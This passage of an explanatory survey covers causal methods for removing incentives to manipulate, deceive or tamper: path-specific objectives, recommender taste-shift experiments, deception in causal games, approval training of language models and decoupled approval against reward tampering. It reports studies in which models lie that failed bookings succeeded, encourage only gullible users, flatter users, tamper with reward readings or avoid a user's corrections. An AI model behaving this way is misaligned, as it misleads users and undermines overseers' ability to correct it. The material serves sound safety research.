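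Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time, so it may barge by accident. They judged the results with an "oracle" score, which subtracts 11 for barging. In a game this simple, a designer could train on the oracle score itself, and any penalty above 9 would be enough. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty.

| Agent | What it does | Reward | Path-specific score | Oracle score |
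|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | barges, then takes the short way | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, random a tenth of the time | takes the long way, or the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The restriction reduces the agent's reward by nine tenths, which is acceptable only because the reward leaves out something the designer cares about. In the last row, the gap between 1.43 and 0.9, at 11 points per barge, means the agent knocks the person into the river in roughly one game in twenty. It then adapts by taking the short way, because the person's position at that moment is the new fixed state. If it had kept taking the long way after an accident, its oracle score would have been a little under 0.5.

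This flexibility comes from resetting the fixed state to its present value at every step, and it is not always desirable. If the delicate state were the reward program and an accident corrupted it, an agent that reset its baseline would go on to collect the corrupted reward. In that case the designer would do better to keep a copy of the original program and score every action with it. Resetting also lets small side effects add up, because each becomes part of the next baseline and the objective doesn't reward the agent for reversing it.

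#### A tie between barging and not barging

The path-specific objective gives the agent no reason to avoid barging. With the person held on the path, a plan to barge once and then take the long way scores 0 + 1 = 1, the same as taking the long way at once. A small penalty for each step would break the tie in favour of taking the long way at once. But if barging earned a reward of even 0.1, the plan that begins with a barge would score at least 1.1. The agent would barge, find the person in the river at the next step, and take the short way for a reward of 10. It would act just like the ordinary agent, although it barged only for the 0.1. To protect the person in such a game, the designer would have to penalize the harm itself, as impact measures try to do.

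A badly chosen default policy can also make barging attractive. Suppose the baseline comes from a policy that picks among the three actions at random. After one step of that policy, the person is in the river a third of the time. In the simulation, the agent can therefore waste a step, then take the short way if it has opened up and the long way if it has not, for an expected reward of

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 10 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 = 4$$

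Trying the blocked path and barging each waste only one step, so both beat the long way's score of 1. The agent has no incentive to control the person's position, but it may well barge.

### Why experiments cannot measure the effect

The barging game is small enough to simulate exactly. With real users, Farquhar and colleagues point out, experiments such as showing different posts to randomly chosen groups cannot estimate the path-specific effect beyond a single step. This follows from a result that Avin and colleagues proved in 2005.

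The AZT question about antibiotics has the same problem. Pneumonia affects survival directly, and it also determines who takes antibiotics. To answer the question, a researcher would need each patient's pneumonia to affect survival directly as it does with AZT, but to determine antibiotic use as it would have without AZT. No patient can be in both conditions. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because its "story" changes between paths.

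In general, a variable is a recanting witness if the treatment reaches it along kept arrows and it then affects the outcome along both a kept path and a cut one. Avin and colleagues prove that, in a graph without hidden common causes, experiments can determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so they never need two values at once, and experiments can answer the matching question about painkillers. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) equivalently requires each arrow out of the treatment to carry a single treatment value.

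For an agent that acts over several steps, the robust state $S_1$ just after the first action is a recanting witness, because the objective includes its direct effect on later rewards but excludes its effect through later delicate states. In a one-step problem, the only arrow to cut comes from the action itself, so there is no recanting witness and experiments are enough to estimate the objective.

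#### Two worlds that no experiment can tell apart

Avin and colleagues prove the negative result with a pair of models that give the same results in every possible experiment but have different path-specific effects. Their numbers also fit a story about a recommender. A site shows either a gardening video, which is the default, or an angry one. Some users then read the comments, and reading them hardens the user's opinions. Users who read the comments or have hardened opinions always return the next day, and other users return half the time. The designer wants to score the angry video without counting its effect on opinions. There are three equally common types of user, and the two worlds differ in who reads the comments after the angry video:

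| User type | Reads comments after gardening video (both worlds) | After angry video, world A | After angry video, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |

In both worlds, a randomised trial would show that a third of users read the comments after the gardening video and two thirds after the angry one. It would also show that five sixths of users return after the angry video. The results would still match across the two worlds if experimenters made users read the comments or changed their opinions directly.

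The path-specific score combines the comment-reading that follows the angry video with the opinions that follow the gardening video. In world A, every user reads the comments after exactly one of the two videos, so each has either read them or has hardened opinions, and all of them return. The score is 1. In world B, users of type 3 read the comments after neither video and return only half the time, so the score is 5/6. If a third video had a known score of 0.9, the angry video would score higher than it in world A and lower in world B. The designer could not learn from any experiment on users which of these two videos scores higher under the objective.

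Later work describes this limit more precisely but does not remove it. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) extends the criterion to graphs with hidden common causes, where a whole group of variables can act as the witness. Opinions are likely to have many such causes, including friends and news from elsewhere. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) splits a treatment's effect into four paths and finds that researchers still cannot estimate the two through the witness separately without stronger assumptions about how the data arise. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out one such assumption, that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds. In the video example, this would mean that knowing whether a user reads the comments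 after one video does not help predict whether they would have read them after the other. Nobody can check this by observation, because the same user cannot be observed in both situations. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an easier exception. Because effects add up in these models, researchers can separate the paths even when there is a witness.

### What a simulator supplies

In a simulator, the designer can test the default action and the candidate action on the same user. The designer first runs the default action, records how the user's opinions develop, and resets the simulation with the same random numbers. The second run uses the candidate action but overwrites the user's opinions with the recorded ones. The return from the second run is the path-specific score, up to a constant. The designer needs no further assumptions because the program already specifies what each simulated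 user would do under either action.

However, the score is only as accurate as the simulator. Two designers could build simulators, one of world A and one of world B, that both match every experiment on real users but train agents to show different videos. Farquhar and colleagues accept that estimates will sometimes be inaccurate, but reply that all their approximations still remove the incentive, since none of them lets the action influence the delicate state. This holds for the simulated graph, but it doesn't ensure that the agent chooses the action that would score highest if calculated correctly. A simulator learned from data can also make the error Armstrong and Gorman described, attributing a change of opinion to some other variable that the designer left free.

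Impact measures can avoid the identification problem. Carey observes that a penalty can compare a variable's distribution across users under the agent's policy with its distribution under a baseline policy. Experimenters can measure each distribution on a separate group of users, so no user has to be under both policies at once.

### Deciding what goes in the graph

A simulator also needs a causal graph, and critics can fairly ask where a designer would get one. Carey answers that designers often know which variables affect which, even when they don't know by how much, because many of the arrows follow from their own choices about the agent and its reward. This argument is more convincing for a reward program, whose inputs are written down, than for a user's opinions. Carey also concedes that a branching tree of possible events sometimes describes a situation better than a fixed graph.

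Beliefs are also difficult to handle because the designer must observe the delicate state at least partly. Farquhar and colleagues show that the mathematics still works if the agent cannot see all of it, but the designer then has to cut the paths through the hidden part too, and must know the hidden values to compute the score. The designer knows these values in a simulator, but for real people someone has to infer them from behaviour, and errors in that inference carry over into the score.

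Choosing what to protect is partly a moral decision, as the paper acknowledges. In its recommender simulation, it treats users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, on the grounds that there is nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. A designer worried about compulsive use might protect loyalty too. This is still easier than the judgment the method replaces, because the designer only has to decide whether the agent may benefit from changing a variable, not which values of the variable are best.

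Protecting everything that might be delicate does not solve the problem. Holtman considered this approach for the mobile game in which a program picks a player's opponents to increase weapon sales. A designer could protect the player's ranking of the weapons, then their knowledge of the game, and then whatever else links the choice of opponent to purchases. Each addition weakens the program's ability to increase sales. Holtman concluded that, in practice, a designer who wanted to go that far could more easily choose opponents at random.

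## Path-specific objectives in trained networks: recommenders and deception

Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific objectives on small neural networks that recommend articles on a simulated news site from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A recommender can make clicks easier to predict by changing what its users like, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Designers want some of these shifts, such as the change in a collision-warning system's data when drivers heed the warning and brake in time.

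### The simulated news site

The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender is a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. At each step one user arrives, and the network takes the user's type as input and picks an article for the top of the page. The user then clicks on an article and is more likely to choose a type they like. The network adjusts its weights to predict that click better.

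The recommender's choice also changes the users. Users of that type become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. This imitates people's tendency to stay where they find views like their own. Their interest in that type of article always rises by 0.003, which imitates the illusory truth effect, where people find a claim more believable after they have seen it before. The simulation then rescales the users' ten interests to keep them from growing without limit.

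Krueger and colleagues ran 20 networks side by side, each with its own copy of the site. Every ten steps, an algorithm called population-based training replaced the least accurate fifth of the networks with copies of the most accurate fifth. For comparison, they also ran the networks without copying.

Each weight adjustment depends only on the current click, so the adjustments don't reward a network for changing its users, but copying does. Suppose two networks predict equally well, but one has been showing articles that put off its least predictable users. By the time the algorithm compares them, that network's audience is easier to predict, so its accuracy is higher. The algorithm then copies its weights, and the copy also tends to put off those users.

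Over 20 trials, copying made the networks accurate sooner, but it also made users' tastes change faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and usually collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Copying was associated with more shift than ordinary training only at accuracies above 60%, and with less shift below that.

### A game against one's past self

A simpler test isolates the cause. An agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent is its own previous move:

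| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward at the current step than cooperating, but an agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained agents to maximize only the current reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Cooperating corresponds to shifting users, since it lowers the current reward and raises later ones.

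Agents trained without copying learned to defect. With copying and large populations, they often learned to cooperate under the same reward, because the algorithm compared agents by their reward at the end of an interval, when habitual cooperators were ahead. Copying thus revealed an incentive that the short-sighted training had hidden. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and experience, and "revealed" if it would.

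Even without copying, Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action from experience, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs when it started with a cooperative previous move and a memory of a bad result from defecting. An agent that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so its experience of cooperating comes mostly from favourable situations, which makes cooperation look better than it is. Setting an agent to ignore future rewards therefore did not guarantee that it would behave as if it ignored them.

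### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If a learner cooperates or makes its users more predictable, the benefit goes to the next learner in that environment. If there are more environments than steps between the algorithm's comparisons of the learners, no learner returns to the same environment before the next comparison.

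In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the level seen without copying, except in small populations with very frequent copying. With ten learners and copying at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

The method failed on the news site. Combined with copying, it had no clear effect on how fast or how far users shifted, and without copying it mainly hampered learning. The 20 sites start with identical users, but the user groups diverge as different networks act on them, so the best recommendation on one site may be wrong on another. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method did not suit this environment.

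### Scoring networks on baseline tastes

Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation with 100 random seeds. They treated users' tastes as delicate and applied the path-specific objective to the score that decided which networks to copy. This score used baseline tastes instead of the tastes users had developed, so making its users' tastes more predictable no longer raised a network's score.

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three kinds of baseline, with users' starting tastes as the fixed state and random recommendations as the default policy. By the end of training, all three had reduced the drift in tastes compared with ordinary copying. The default-policy version did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and loyalty changed about as fast as before because the designers had deliberately left that channel open. The extra computation added less than 15%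 to training time.

Closing a channel in this trained system had the intended effect with little downside, but the conditions were favourable because the program stores tastes as a table of numbers that the experimenters could read and replace. They also knew the rule by which recommendations change tastes.

#### Why tastes still drifted

Users' tastes still changed under all three versions. The simulation raises a user's interest in whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing each user their favourite topic, which strengthens their preference for it. Tastes on this site were therefore not stable, since predicting clicks well changes them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues could not say how much of the remaining drift was harmful, because they had no account of how a recommender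 should treat users' preferences.

The same mechanism explains why context swapping at first reduced drift but eventually increased it. Changing sites at every step slowed learning, so early recommendations were less accurate and changed tastes less. Later, the variety of users acted as a regulariser, keeping the networks from fitting the peculiarities of one audience. This made their recommendations more accurate, which increased drift. Context swapping also weakened the incentive without removing it, because each network eventually returned to sites it had already influenced.

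### Adding a penalty for shifted tastes

To limit the drift itself, a designer needs a reward term that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues built one by scoring each recommended item three times: by the user's actual tastes, by their starting tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The last two scores closely resemble path-specific objectives with a fixed-state and a default-policy baseline, respectively. But the penalized recommender is trained on the sum of all three scores, so changing users' tastes still increases its reward if this raises the first score by more than it lowers the other two.

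Their simulated users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the site to satisfy, and in some regions of taste their choices are easier to predict. The average scores over 1,000 simulated users were:

| Recommender | By actual tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
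| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but from items that its users would have found worthless at the start. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, but the recommender then chose items that would have been valuable to users whether or not the site had changed them.

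These figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, whose tastes the experimenters could see. A real company sees only what it showed and what people chose. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a network on 7,500 records of ten choices each. They used it to infer the hidden tastes and how they change, and then as a simulator for training new recommenders. The penalized long-term recommender trained in this simulator had a true sum of 15.52, against 3.36 for an unpenalized one.

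The learned simulator was less reliable for evaluation. It estimated the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, although it still ranked the penalized one well ahead. An audit based on such a model could therefore underestimate manipulation while correctly identifying the worse system. The method also requires assuming how people choose between items given their tastes. Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed the environment so that a long-term recommender would learn to manipulate.

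### Deception as a channel

Deception also works through a causal channel, because a deceiver benefits from what someone else comes to believe and do. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) studied deception in structural causal games, which are causal influence diagrams with several agents. They used a definition from earlier work by Ward and others, under which a signaller deceives a target if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target believes something false as a result, and the signaller does not believe that falsehood. Under this definition, beliefs are inferred from behaviour. For example, the target believes that the signaller is strong if the target acts as it would on seeing that this was true, and would have acted differently on seeing that it was false.

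In their first game, the signaller is an army that is strong with probability 0.9. It can defend or retreat, and the target sees which before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target wants to attack only a weak army.

Without any restriction, the signaller learns to always defend. The target attacks only armies that retreat, so a weak army that defends scores 2, while one that honestly retreats is attacked and scores 1. Sahbane and colleagues then cut the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's decision during training. The signaller could now gain only the point for the suitable action, not anything from changing the target's decision, so it learned to retreat when weak. Averaged over both types, honesty lowers its score from 2.9 to 2.8.

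The agent trained with the cut was honest in this game because a weak army also had its own reason to retreat. If weak armies, like strong ones, preferred to defend, the agent would still defend and mislead the target, but only as a side effect, which the definition does not count as deception.

The second game shows that cutting the whole channel removes the incentive to inform or teach as well as the incentive to lie. The signaller knows a number, 0, 1 or 2, and sends a report to a target who bets on it. The signaller usually earns points when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the target into a particular wrong bet. All of its reward depends on the target's decision, so with the arrow cut, every policy scored the same and the agent learned nothing, not even to report the number truthfully.

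A method called shielding did better. It starts from a policy known to be honest and accepts an improved policy only after checking that it does not deceive in any possible situation. It found the best honest policy in both games. But it needs an honest policy to start from, and checking every situation is feasible only in very small games. Both games last a single step, the target's policy is fixed, and the training was a minimal form of reinforcement learning.

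The definition is harder to apply to a language model because it requires establishing what the model intends. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments in which what the recipient knew, the persona given to the model and the objectives in its prompt all affected the model's preference for deceptive answers. But a model playing a profit-maximising character concealed more even when concealment worked against the character's stated objective. The experiments therefore did not establish that the model had a deceptive objective of its own.

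### Language models trained on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training language models with the channel left open. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

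Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways of getting approval. When a booking tool returned an error, it told users that the booking had succeeded, since they could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. It encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When users were unsure about trying something harmful that they would enjoy in the short term, it left out the dangers. Conversations lasted only one or two replies, so none of this required long-term planning. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

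Not all users would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% did and the rest gave sensible feedback. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their descriptions and encouraged only them. In the main experiment, these descriptions hinted that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such hints.

#### Attempted remedies

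Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did raise the model's scores on safety tests, so the scores overstated the improvement. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it sometimes produced subtler manipulation. In the booking task, the model trained on filtered data stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

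Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model. Later work also suggests that no single test will be enough. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. Across the first five settings, the average correlation between the models' rankings was only 0.055, and the model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales.

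#### Which of these harms a closed channel would prevent

Williams and colleagues cite path-specific objectives and preference-shift penalties as proposed solutions, but doubt that any is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions. Their own tasks show part of the difficulty. The lie about the booking earns approval because the user believes it. Scoring the reply as if the user believed what an honest reply would have led them to believe would remove that reward.

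The drug user, by contrast, already wants encouragement before the model replies, and approves because they get it. Holding their wishes fixed would leave the reward for encouraging them unchanged, just as a frozen click model keeps recommending political posts to moderate users who already like them. To prevent this harm, the designer would have to judge the advice itself.

### Evidence from real users

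Williams and colleagues' experiments had no human users, but evidence from deployed chatbots has accumulated since. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among several changes that may have contributed. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

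Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the model because its automated test results were good and users in a trial liked it. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had learned to elicit.

Meta ran a more controlled experiment, described by Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of its chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then compared three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

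| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily optimised model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the middle version. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

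Meta's reward model was fixed during this training, much like the frozen click model, so the chatbot could not raise its reward by altering live users. But the reward model had learned from hearts given by people who had already read the replies. If a reply got a heart because it changed the reader's mood, the reward model would learn to favour similar replies. The experiment measured hearts and tone but not users' beliefs, so it can't distinguish pleasing people from influencing them.

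Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for influence more directly. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of any one kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the more harmful reply higher.

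One would expect this pattern if approval rewards influence over users, but Sharma and colleagues note that it could also reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Their data are observational, so they don't show that training on approval caused the behaviour. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found in simulations that training models to win over audiences increased deception and disinformation along with sales, votes and engagement.

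### Path-specific objectives for language models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a large language model on a path-specific objective. One obstacle is that a user's beliefs are much harder to isolate than tastes were on the simulated news site, where the program could overwrite a table of tastes and leave everything else alone. A language model playing the user has no separate entry for the belief that a booking succeeded. The sentence that informs the user also creates that belief, so the experimenters would need a way to remove this effect and keep the others.

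The closest recent methods use causal graphs to correct the reward model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) addresses features such as length, which can sway human raters without making a reply better. Ideally, changing only a reply's length would not change its reward, but testing this exactly would require matched pairs of replies, which rarely exist. The method instead penalizes reward models whose internal features depend statistically on length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits a reward model's internal representation into a part that should predict human preference and a part that should not, and trains the second part to carry no information about the reward. The paper tests this method on length and sycophancy.

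These methods block a route from an irrelevant feature of the reply to the reward, whereas a path-specific objective for manipulation would have to block a route through the person reading the reply. A convincing lie can still earn a high rating from someone who believes it, and a reward model can discount the lie only if its designers can tell that it is false.

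## Feedback the agent can tamper with: decoupled approval

An agent tampers when it raises its measured reward by corrupting the process that measures it. The causal channel runs from the agent's action, through the person or program that supplies the feedback, to the agent's reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, either by editing the program that computes reward or by influencing the feedback that trains the function. It can also leave the function unchanged and give it false inputs, like a self-driving car that uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have reached its destination.

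In their example, an agent in a small grid world pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, where the designer wants only diamonds. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward for a diamond and for a rock, and the agent can flip either by stepping on a particular square. At first the numbers wrongly reward rocks, but the user corrects them if the agent passes by. The best policy for an ordinary agent is to set both numbers to +1 and collect everything. In a second version, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent sees in the goal area, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

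### Judging plans by the current reward function

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to score every plan with the reward function the agent has now. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at step $t$. An ordinary agent planning at step $k$ maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ over future steps, so it gains from replacing $\Theta_t$ with something more generous. Under current-reward-function optimisation, it maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ instead. A plan to rewrite the program tomorrow earns nothing extra, because today's program does the scoring. (As a path-specific objective, this is a fixed-state baseline for the reward program.)

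The agent may still resist legitimate corrections. If it foresees that a corrected reward function would redirect its later actions, it has a reason to prevent the correction. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a second version, which plans as if it would always follow its current reward function, even if its program changes. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the squares, so the user corrects it on its way and it gathers diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

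The argument assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents can read the function, the agent might benefit from changing it, for example by convincing them that it will cooperate.

Scoring with the current function doesn't help against false inputs, because that function would count the taped-on pictures of diamonds too. For that problem, Everitt and colleagues discuss computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its camera. An agent that needs to predict what it will see after removing the pictures has to keep track of the real diamonds. But the reward function must then interpret the agent's internal model correctly, and further training can change what the parts of that model represent. Everitt and colleagues argue for all these designs on theoretical grounds and leave experiments to others.

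### Judging by a reward function the agent could not have influenced

Suppose a person tells an agent to maximise whatever reward they will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write in the envelope itself. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) suggest instead telling the agent to maximise the reward that person would have written if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own note, but that note is no evidence of what the person would have written. More generally, the designer picks a harmless default policy, and the agent optimises the reward function that would have resulted from following it.

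Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. A weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the agent cannot shift the average of the reward functions it might learn. They use a game of chess to show why the weaker condition is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. Whether or not it swaps, it has an even chance of ending up with each goal, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps them, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

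In the experiments, a simulated child chooses between two careers in a grid world. A future banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money, a future doctor gets 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1. An ordinary agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks, and gives the two careers equal weight if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the right career. The experimenters score both agents by her answer.

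| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody, takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

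In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what its mother will say, but walks over to ask her anyway because only an answer it has heard counts. Going straight to the money would have been better for both a banker and a doctor. In the second row, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids asking, because staying uncertain lets it value the money at half of 10.

The counterfactual agent must predict what would have happened under the default policy, which is easy in a grid world with four possible pairs of answers. It may also ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues add that such agents still want information about the reward function and might interrogate the user to get it. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable,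 so designers would have to settle much in advance.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a method that needs no such predictions from the agent. A supervisor rates how good an action is overall, including its later consequences, and the agent maximises only the rating at the current step. Normally the supervisor would rate the action the agent has just taken, so an action that inflates the rating benefits from doing so. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy $\pi_\theta$. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. The true rating is $\delta(s,k)$, but $a$ may have corrupted the feedback, so the agent receives

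$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

where $s'$ is the state that $a$ leads to and $c_{s'}$ is the corruption in that state. The policy-gradient version of the method then changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\; \tilde d$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the gradient points in the direction that makes $k$ more likely. A high rating therefore reinforces the action the agent asked about, whichever action it took. Because $a$ and $k$ are independent, the corruption contributes $\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] \times \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$ to the average update. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities sum to one, so on average the policy changes as it would have without corruption.

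An example from the paper's appendix gives numbers to work with. An agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. Suppose it currently does each half the time. If the supervisor rates the action taken, working brings 1 and tampering brings 10, so training favours tampering. With decoupling, four cases are equally likely:

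| Action taken | Action asked about | True rating | Rating received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | work | 1 | 11 |
| Tamper | tamper | 0 | 10 |

Questions about work receive an average rating of 6, and questions about tampering receive 5. The difference of 1 matches the difference between the true ratings, so training favours work. This holds however often the agent tampers. If it tampers 99% of the time, the averages are 10.9 and 9.9. Individual updates can still push the agent the wrong way, as in the last row, and the corruption cancels out only over many updates.

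#### When corruption depends on the question

The proof requires the corruption to be the same whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, because an action may raise its own ratings in particular. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that flattery is helpful, and so raise the user's ratings of flattery but not of honest criticism.

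Suppose that tampering in the example adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. Questions about work now always get a rating of 1. Questions about tampering get 10 if the agent has just tampered and 0 otherwise, so they average $10q$ if it tampers with probability $q$. Training therefore favours work when $q$ is below 0.1 and tampering when $q$ is above 0.1. Without decoupling, it would favour tampering at any value of $q$. Decoupling thus protects an agent that rarely tampers at first, but leads one that often tampers to tamper more. Uesato and colleagues suspected that their guarantee might still hold when such actions are rare. If tampering instead replaces every rating with the same number, the ratings carry no information, so no method can learn from them.

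Decoupling can also fail because the policy changes during training. Uesato and colleagues tested a Q-learning version on the original example, in which the corruption doesn't depend on the question. At each step, the agent draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, but from the same policy. When that policy favours tampering, the agent tampers more and asks about tampering more, so over the whole of training, questions about tampering coincide with inflated ratings. Making larger updates for actions that the agent seldom asks about corrects this. With the correction, the agent preferred work for more than 80% of training in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none without decoupling.

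### Tampering in a simulated world

To test these methods on neural networks, the researchers needed an environment where the agent could alter its own feedback. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks represents the reward. The agent reads its reward from the blocks but can also push, carry or throw them. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading.

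The main task was to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 each, and a large one worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode. For approval, Uesato and colleagues used a network they had trained on the true reward, with no blocks involved. The network did not check for tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10.

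| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward, which the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

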